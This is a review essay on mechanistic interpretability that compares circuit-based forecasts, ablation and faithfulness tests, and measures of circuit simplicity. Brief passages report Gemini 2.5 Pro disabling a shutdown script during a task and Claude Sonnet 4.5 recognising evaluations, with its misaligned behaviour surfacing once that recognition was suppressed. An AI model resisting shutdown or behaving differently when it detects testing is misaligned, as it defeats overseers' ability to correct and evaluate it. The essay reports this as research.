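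Every model classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, while a small third group looked only at the first symbol and accepted any string that began with "(". The models in this last group can't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong, so their accuracy there didn't reveal it.

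To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings only. A string violates the nesting rule at position $j$ if more parentheses have closed than opened by then. They counted a head as tracking violations on a string if some threshold $t$ separates the two kinds of position:

$$a(j) \ge t \iff o(j) < c(j)$$

Here $a(j)$ is the attention from the end of the string to position $j$, and $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to that point. A head that singles out the positions without violations also counts. To qualify, a head had to track violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain positions both with and without them. The nesting rule needs this information, unlike the counting rule.

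Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Attention heads also helped predict behaviour in a different task, in which 79 language models turned statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. A model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Models whose heads attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to move that auxiliary on new ones.

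But the heads didn't necessarily produce the behaviour they predicted. The researchers forced every head in the parenthesis models to spread its attention evenly. Models whose heads always attended to violations became worse at following the nesting rule on new strings. Another type of head attends to violations only when the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attends to the remaining positions. Models with these heads became better at following the rule when their attention was even, so the heads had been hindering the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads barely changed behaviour on new sentences.

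Li and colleagues accept this. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance, a link that is informative even if hair colour doesn't cause the tolerance. But this is a serious limitation for a circuit explanation, because a correct forecast doesn't show that the parts named in the explanation produce the behaviour. The forecasts also came from patterns across hundreds of models, whereas someone studying a deployed model usually has just one. Predictive and causal evidence can agree. Li and colleagues mention that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected attention patterns in a counting task, proposed a specific way for the model to fail, and built a "visual illusion" that confirmed their causal account.

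In the same experiments, evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed accuracy on new strings substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on new ones. If so, anyone who relies on ablation alone can miss a mechanism that matters a great deal on other inputs.

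### Useful results or full understanding

Some researchers now think interpretability should be judged by whether it produces useful results, and a forecast is one kind of useful result. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures progress by proxy tasks, objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. When the aim is to understand something, the proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction. The post's examples include handcrafted adversarial prompts and predictions about interventions, so the repeated-name experiment would count. However, the team is wary of GPT-2 small because its quirks may not carry over to more capable models.

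The team bases its case partly on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. During 2024 it worked on reconstructing activations more accurately from fewer features, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from testing a prediction that a classifier built on these features would work better on new kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false, which helped persuade the team to put less effort into the method.

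The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script after being told that the script would shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so their explanation had correctly predicted behaviour on a new input without using a circuit.

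Examining the model's internals helped in another case. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the mechanism. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses this case to argue for tying research to objective tasks.

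In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that full mechanistic understanding is still the right aim. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The difference matters most when rival hypotheses are hard to tell apart from outside, such as whether or not a model is scheming. He also thinks understanding is more likely to apply to future systems, because developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it is about to stop working.

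Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. Researchers can replace activations with the values an explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance drops. By his account, every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. He cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, in models specially trained to have few connections, as an advance on the IOI circuit's two dozen whole attention heads.

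A commenter on Gao's post objects that no person could hold all the detail of such a system in mind, and that even a reliable answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might make the answer false. If the aim is only to get more robust answers than other methods do, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. The field hasn't settled the matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both positions among six current orientations in interpretability.

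The two sides agree more about predictions than their names suggest. Gao promises a warning before a method fails under new conditions, which is a prediction about a new kind of input or model. But his proposed measures are based on what happens when researchers replace signals inside the model. The weak correlation that Li and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that success on such tests will bring the promised warning. The pragmatic position has the opposite gap, because subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations was useful but doesn't support any particular account of how the model recognises a test.

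### What a circuit must add to a behavioural forecast

The Gemini experiment suggests comparing every forecast from a circuit with the best forecast someone could make without looking inside the model. In a fair test, two forecasters would see the same record of the model's past answers, and one would also see the circuit. Both would record their forecasts for the same new inputs before anyone ran the model on them. The difference between their scores would measure the circuit's contribution. The forecaster without the circuit should be free to use the model's accuracy on similar prompts, its confidence, and any simple rule that fits its answers.

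This baseline can be hard to beat. On the prompts with the extra "Mary", a forecaster who ignores the extra mention puts the chance of the right name at 99.3%, as on ordinary sentences. A forecaster who takes the IOI rule literally puts it at 50%. The true rate was 76.6%, so the average squared error is 0.231 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, reverses the order (1.17 against 0.69, where lower is better). The circuit correctly implies that the model will do worse on these prompts, but not by how much, so using it isn't clearly better than ignoring it.

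*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair test. It compares how well two things predict which of a model's answers are right: signals inside the model, and the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own output. The experiments mainly use Llama 3 8B, and the tasks include IOI.

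1. Use distributed alignment search to find the signal that records whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on the test prompt and store this signal.
3. Copy the signal into runs on $k$ ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the output is the name in the position that the signal should indicate.

In symbols, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*\right]$$

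where $\hat{y}_i$ is the name the model outputs on ordinary prompt $i$ after the swap, $y_i^*$ is the name the algorithm predicts, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high score means that the test prompt produced a signal the model can use, so its answer is probably right. The researchers call this counterfactual simulation.

They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for the better version of each method in four of their ten new settings.

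| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The gain was large where researchers knew the algorithm well and small where they knew only part of it. Confidence was a strong baseline on familiar inputs. It scored 0.94 on IOI and beat counterfactual simulation on the exam questions (0.81 against 0.79). Huang and colleagues suggest that the causal model of the exam task is very incomplete because the questions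 have little in common except their multiple-choice format.

Using the model's internal activations did not guarantee a better forecast. A standard probe, a small classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt, scored 0.82 on familiar IOI sentences but 0.44 on rephrased ones, worse than guessing. On the same rephrased sentences, a probe that read the causal signal scored 0.67, while one that read the background information scored 0.75. Signals with higher interchange intervention accuracy usually gave better forecasts, but this pattern disappeared when that accuracy was close to 1. Some signals in early layers passed the swap test and still forecast poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

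Counterfactual simulation and confidence both require running the model on the test input, so they assess an answer rather than predict it beforehand. Huang and colleagues also picked changes they had already seen lower the model's accuracy. Their baseline was the model's confidence, not a person or program that had studied its past behaviour. They tested an algorithm and the place where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables, so a list of heads and edges might do better or worse.

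Li and colleagues predicted behaviour on new strings without running the models on them. They checked that attention patterns improved on predictions from training settings such as the number of layers, which is a useful baseline because single-layer models never learned the nesting rule. But that baseline doesn't include behavioural tests. A researcher who looks for heads that track violations already has both rules in mind, and can run the model on a string for which the rules give different answers. The case for internal evidence is stronger where no such test is available or where the model can recognise the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

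## Does a faithfulness score measure the circuit or the test?

Researchers can't run a circuit by itself, because its components take input from parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. They have to put something in place of those parts, and the faithfulness score depends on what they choose. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for their IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, some of the scores were above 100% or below 0%.

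### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The table shows the options for each choice and those used in two of these tests: Wang and colleagues' evaluation of the IOI circuit and Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm.

| Choice | Options | IOI evaluation | ACDC |
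|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt, noise | Mean | Another prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit names | Only those named | All |
| Direction | Disrupt a clean run, or repair an altered one | Disrupt | Disrupt |
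| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else | Everything else |

Granularity is how finely the researcher divides the model. Among the component types, a path is one complete route from input to output. Some researchers choose replacement values at random or adversarially, besides using the usual ones.

Token positions matter because the IOI circuit specifies where each head acts. A duplicate token head, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the second "John". A test can follow this specification by replacing the head's output at all other tokens, or it can ignore positions.

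Direction and set combine into four tests with different targets:

- Replace the circuit's signals in a clean run, and the behaviour should disappear.
- Replace everything else in a clean run, and the behaviour should remain.
- Put the circuit's clean signals into an altered run, and the behaviour should return.
- Put everything else's clean signals into an altered run, and the behaviour should stay absent.

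Restoring a behaviour in an altered run can be easier than keeping it in a clean one. When a researcher restores a head's clean output, later components outside the circuit can use it and contribute to the behaviour. If every edge outside the circuit carries altered signals, information about the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

Testing whether a circuit preserves a behaviour on its own can also give a different result from testing whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the target word's probability to a fifth or less for only 11. On some prompts, other pathways supported the same word.

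### Rescoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by replacing nodes. Miller and colleagues replaced edges at the specified positions, the test that best fits the original claim. The median score was well above 100%, so on a typical prompt the circuit scored "Mary" above "John" by a wider margin than GPT-2 small does.

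Other changes to the test affected the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores fell when the test ignored token positions, and rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. The circuit did better on sentences that name the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than on sentences that name the recipient first.

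Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. When they replaced edges, the docstring circuit scored significantly better under mean ablation than under resampling. It also scored poorly when they kept it only at the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that it is also important at other positions.

The other circuit helps the language model Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the whole model, about a third of its answers are correct, which is the rate expected from guessing. With resampling, none are correct, because the replacement signals come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and carry a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling. Its discoverers were only trying to find where the model recalls the sport, so this score doesn't refute their findings.

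### Two ways to average

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. A researcher can divide the circuit's average by the model's, or work out a percentage for each prompt and average those:

$$\frac{(2+1.5)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} \approx 78\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4}+\frac{1.5}{0.5}\right) = 175\%$$

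Wang and colleagues divided the averages, as Arora and colleagues still do. When Miller and colleagues instead averaged the percentages for IOI, the result was substantially higher.

Averaging percentages is unreliable because the model barely prefers either name on some prompts. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

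Dividing the averages avoids this problem but lets errors cancel. In the example, the circuit falls short by 2 on one prompt and overshoots by 1 on the other. The two averages differ by only 0.5, even though the circuit is off by an average of 1.5 per prompt.

The IOI circuit's errors cancel in this way. Its scores on individual prompts vary so much that the middle half can span 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. A researcher could also average the absolute error across prompts or use KL divergence. Neither measure can be negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel.

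### The correct circuit can depend on the replacement

A compiled model gives the clearest case because its program is known. One such model, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The parts that matter are the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output.

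One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head. The head uses only the tokens' positions from this edge, and the positions are numbered the same way in every string. Resampling therefore preserves this information, and the model still works when the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit then has to include the edge.

Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms using the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, but all three used or approximated resampling, and they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer instead and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. An algorithm can therefore score badly on a benchmark with a known answer because it searches for a slightly different circuit.

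Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. If finding the tokens' positions is part of X-Proportion's task, the edge belongs in the circuit. Zero ablation suits an IOI circuit meant to include the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next. With mean ablation, the circuit only has to choose the right name, given that the model will output a name.

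This explains why zero ablation and resampling disagree on X-Proportion, but it doesn't fully explain the IOI results. Averaging over 100 prompts instead of 50 doesn't define a new task, and neither does averaging percentages. The differences these choices cause are measurement problems, and stating the task more carefully wouldn't remove them.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so scores that are too high or too low do little harm if they still rank the circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores do rank circuits correctly. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that no circuit had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

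Each circuit received two scores. The validation score $F$ measures how closely its output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts (it is the KL divergence with the sign reversed, so higher is better). The held-out score $Q$ is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. The exception is greater-than, where $Q$ counts any year later than the starting year as correct. The researchers always computed $Q$ under resampling, but computed $F$ under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. They call a pair misranked if

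$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

where $B$ is the better circuit on held-out prompts and $W$ is the worse one.

To rule out faults in search algorithms, they first made circuits by editing published ones, replacing anywhere from one component to three quarters of the components with others from outside the circuit. The table shows how often the validation score misranked two edited circuits for the same task. In the acronym task, the model predicts the letters of a three-letter acronym.

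| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the greater-than task, validating with zero ablation led to choosing the worse circuit in more than half of the circuit pairs. No single type of ablation was the worst on every task, since mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation did on IOI.

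Geng and colleagues repeated this with ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits. For one model, they made 30 circuits by replacing 83 of the true circuit's 111 edges. Under zero ablation, all 30 scored better than the true circuit, although the circuits agreed with the full model on only about 11% of answers on average. None beat the true circuit under resampling or mean ablation. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the true circuit is known independently of $Q$.

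They then turned to circuits from four search methods: ACDC, EAP-IG, its simpler predecessor EAP, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. They ran each method up to 30 times with different prompts and compared its circuits with one another. Under resampling, the validation score preferred the worse circuit in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. These figures cover the four tasks in the table above. Pooling the methods gives 5,316 pairs:

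| Replacement used for validation | Pairs misranked | Median loss in $Q$ when misranked | Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 0.67 points | 0.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 points | 2.6% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 points | 9.5% |

Most of the errors under resampling are tiny. The researchers ran each held-out prompt with replacement signals from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is based on 300 answers. A loss of 0.67 points is two of those answers, and a new set of prompts could easily reverse it.

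Choosing at random would misrank about 42% of all pairs, since about 15% tie on $Q$ and can't count as misranked. Validation under zero ablation was therefore hardly better than chance at ordering these circuits. Under resampling, it correctly ordered about four out of five of the pairs that differed on $Q$.

### What the held-out score can establish

The held-out score also comes from an ablation test. Under resampling, $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of replacement, so any distortion from the replacement affects both. When they disagree, it must be because they use different prompts or measure different things.

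Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 50% and "John" 45%, and that the model and both circuits below give all other words 5%. One circuit gives "Mary" 47% and "John" 48%. Its KL divergence from the model is only 0.002, but its top answer is wrong. Another circuit gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 5%. Its top answer is right, but its KL divergence is 0.69. $F$ ranks the first circuit higher and $Q$ ranks the second higher, so if this happened across many prompts, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked. A researcher who wants to explain the model's uncertainty would prefer $F$'s ranking.

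The figures of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore show that two reasonable measures of agreement often order similar circuits differently, but not that ablation caused the disagreement. Geng and colleagues also tried the logit difference and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers, which misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs under resampling. Both scores are higher when a circuit favors the right answer by a wide margin, whether or not the model does, so they can also disagree with $Q$ for reasons unrelated to ablation.

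The much higher rates under zero ablation show that changing the replacement changes the order, but they don't by themselves show which order is right. If the researchers had computed $Q$ under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable test. The InterpBench model with the 83 swapped edges does provide evidence against zero ablation, at least for that model.

Some evidence also suggests that $Q$ tracks the real mechanism. As the researchers swapped more of the IOI circuit's edges, its average $Q$ fell from 99% to 48%. But small differences in $Q$ don't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism. In one InterpBench model, the true circuit agreed with the full model on 97.8% of answers, while circuits found by EAP-IG agreed on all. The published docstring circuit had a $Q$ of only 34%, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that it does poorly when a test resamples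 edges. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism, so they claim only to have shown errors in ranking behaviour.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. An ablation test replaces some of the inputs to a circuit's components, so the components may respond in ways they never do in the intact model. A better circuit can score lower than a worse one if it is more sensitive to these replacements.

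To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs from the four search methods. In each pair, the worse circuit had a $Q$ at least 0.5 points lower, but $F$ ranked it above the better one on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated $F$. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set made $F$ rank the better circuit higher on both groups of prompts.

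In 60 pairs, restoring very few connections was enough, typically 17 into a single component. Fifty of the 100 errors had occurred under resampling, and restoration reversed 49 of them. So signals from real prompts can distort a circuit's behaviour too, because a signal that is normal in one sentence may conflict with the other signals when it is placed in another.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the signals around a circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion had favoured the worse circuit, because the researchers searched only for restorations that reversed the order. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some restorations might have reversed it by chance. Checking the result on held-out prompts rules out a reversal that works only on the validation prompts, but not a lucky choice of connections. Geng and colleagues report that they ran no matched random controls. A useful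 control would apply the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how many become wrong. If nearly all did, restoration would be changing the order without tending to correct it.

Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would never compute. If a circuit leaves out a name mover head, restoring that head's output gives the circuit part of the answer. Geng and colleagues therefore treat restoration as a way to diagnose errors rather than as a new score. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting it.

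### Removing a part without misleading the rest

One proposal is to choose replacements that do as little damage as possible. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways replacing a signal can harm a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information. Suppose a researcher replaces the S-inhibition heads' signal with one from an IOI sentence in which the other person is the giver. The model loses the information that "John" was repeated, which is deletion. It also receives a signal pointing to the wrong person, which is spoofing.

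Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's answers closest to normal:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when component $A$ always has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so fixing $A$ at $a$ removes all the information $A$ carried about it. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's average damage is an average over the possible values, and that can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. Any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

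The difference is large in practice. For the median component in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this account, most of the damage the usual tests measure for a single component comes from misleading signals.

Optimal ablation also makes the circuits found by hand look better. Li and Janson searched by algorithm for circuits that match the model more closely than the published ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size reduced the mismatch by 29% for IOI and 42% for greater-than. Under the other ablations, circuits smaller than the published ones reduced it by 84–85% and 70–84%. Li and Janson argue that the people who studied these circuits so thoroughly probably found the important parts, so a test under which their circuits look nearly optimal is probably better.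 But this argument uses the circuits to validate the test, so someone who doubts the circuits has no reason to accept it.

The method can also overrate a circuit. Researchers fit the constants on the task, so a constant can carry information that holds for every prompt, such as that the next word should be a name. An IOI circuit that doesn't compute this can still get a good score. The best constants also depend on the circuit, so two circuits run with different replacement values. Searching with ACDC or EAP is impractical as a result, because each candidate circuit would need its own fitting.

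### Matching the test to the claim

Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the test according to what the circuit is supposed to show. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should ablate by position too. The other choices often have no single correct answer, so researchers should describe the whole procedure and say what task they expect the circuit to perform.

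The direction of the test should also match the claim. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which puts clean signals into an altered run to find what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from noising, which puts altered signals into a clean run to find what is necessary to maintain it. In the earlier toy model with two identical circuits, denoising shows that either one is sufficient, and noising shows that neither is necessary. If the model instead needed both circuits, disrupting one would break the behaviour, but restoring only one wouldn't bring it back.

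Researchers can also report results under several ablations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. The choice of ablation can affect a circuit's size as well as its score. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance. A circuit with 100 edges under zero ablation may therefore be as compact an account of a computation as one with 60 edges under mean ablation.

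*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as its main test, while conceding that it is much less strict than causal scrubbing, since even one of scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. The paper argues that implausible signals should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good. The researchers also removed the circuits and confirmed that performance collapsed. The argument is reasonable for a single circuit with a high score, but weaker for comparing two circuits, because the implausible signals may do more harm to the better one.

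Comparing a circuit with random ones under the same ablation at least gives both the same kind of replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 ranked at the top, but this comparison, like the one with Shi and colleagues' random subgraphs, doesn't help a researcher choose between two good circuits.

When two ablations give different results for a circuit, the difference can help show what the circuit is missing. A circuit that works under resampling but fails under zero ablation probably depends on a signal that is the same for every prompt. The researcher can look for that signal by restoring the missing edges one at a time under zero ablation. In X-Proportion, this search would find the edge that carries each token's position to the attention head.

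## Does a small, readable circuit show what the model computes?

A circuit can pass every ablation test and still be too big for anyone to follow. Researchers want compact circuits so that a person can trace how the input leads to the output, spot a step that looks wrong, and predict what the model will do on untested inputs. A circuit's size is only a rough guide to whether a person can do these things. When researchers search hard for small circuits, they sometimes find ones that reach the right answers differently from the model.

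### What counts as small

A circuit's number of nodes, the obvious measure of its size, depends on what the researchers treat as a node. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of six published circuits. The table compares three of these with the IOI circuit and two circuits made of much smaller parts.

| Task | Model | Size of the circuit |
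|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 26 heads |
| Remembering which object is in which box | Llama 7B | 64 heads |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 neurons |
| Closing a string in Python code | A model with mostly zero weights | 12 single neurons and channels |

An attention head is much larger than a neuron, so eight heads are not necessarily simpler than 200 neurons. Each head in GPT-2 small has four 768-by-64 matrices, or about 197,000 weights, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit contain about 5.1 million. The Python circuit has nine edges, each a single weight.

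The reported size of the same circuit can also vary with how its heads are counted. The 26 IOI heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads, but Wang and colleagues get 1.1% by counting each head separately at each token position. Haklay and colleagues list 18 heads in six groups, presumably because they leave out the eight backup name movers.

*Evaluating Explanations* separates three meanings of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very complicated entity counts the same as a simple one. Conciseness is description length, the number of bits it takes to state the explanation to someone with a given background. Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. (The length of a proof is another measure.)

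Description length avoids some of the trouble with counting, but it depends heavily on the reader's background. Specifying which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to the IOI circuit takes about 95 bits, but that is enough only for a reader who already knows what those heads do. Writing out their weights, at 16 bits each, would take more than 80 million bits. Wang and colleagues' account in words is somewhere between the two, since it describes what each class of heads does but not how the weights do it.

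Description length also rewards explanations that share parts. If the same induction heads help with ten tasks, one description can cover all ten, whereas ten separate node counts include the heads ten times. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that most research looks at one circuit at a time, despite evidence that models reuse induction heads across tasks. It also describes how a change of measure helped with sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judge these partly by how few features are active at once, so a method can score well by splitting one feature into many narrower ones. Measuring description length discourages this because splitting makes the list of features longer. But the paper still calls the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

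### Can a reader use the circuit?

No published study appears to have measured how much a circuit helps people predict a model's behaviour. The evidence comes from researchers reading their own circuits and from language models used to interpret circuits.

Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of the six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. For each component, Claude could look at attention patterns, swap signals between prompts, and translate intermediate vectors into likely next words. It proposed several hypotheses, chose the next experiments, and repeated this for 4.5 rounds on average. GPT-5 then matched Claude's descriptions to those in the original papers.

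The descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones, though usually not perfectly. Designing its own experiments didn't clearly help Claude, which did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked for a description in one go.

It's hard to know what the agreement means, because Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit, Claude listed particular heads by layer and number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because it didn't mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and it mostly didn't use the original paper's terms. For the box task, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the paper, but it could still guess an algorithm similar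 to the published one.

To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with scrambled versions. If $r$ is a real result and $r'$ is the same result with its values shuffled, Claude saw

$$(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\, r'$$

An interpreter that only recited the paper would do equally well at any noise level $\alpha$. Claude's accuracy on IOI dropped substantially when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because of memory or because the pattern in the results was still visible through the noise.

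Agreement with a published account is also a poor target if the account is wrong. In an IOI circuit for Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled one head a previous token head. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An interpreter who noticed this and disagreed with the label would get a lower score.

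They therefore tried a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately the weights that determine what the heads copy, and measured how much the output changed. They used the results to score groups of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On IOI, the groups from the original paper scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and Claude's groups averaged 0.03. These scores support the published grouping, but the test doesn't check written descriptions of the groups.

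In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a description helps with prediction. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An algorithm grouped the neurons in the circuit into clusters, and a language model described each cluster. Given only the description and the text, another language model then predicted which words the cluster responds to and which next words it makes more or less likely. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured values.

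| Average over eight clusters | Labels written by people | Descriptions written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Which words the cluster responds to | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which next words it affects | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language models because the system writes several descriptions for each cluster and keeps the one that scores highest on the same examples. For the next-word effects, the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both writes the descriptions and makes the predictions. Each score also covers only one cluster, so a reader might know what every cluster responds to and still be unable to combine the clusters to predict an answer.

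### Training a model to have small circuits

The best case for compactness comes from models that researchers designed to have small circuits. In an ordinary network, most neurons connect to every channel (entry) of the residual stream, so the network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it much harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

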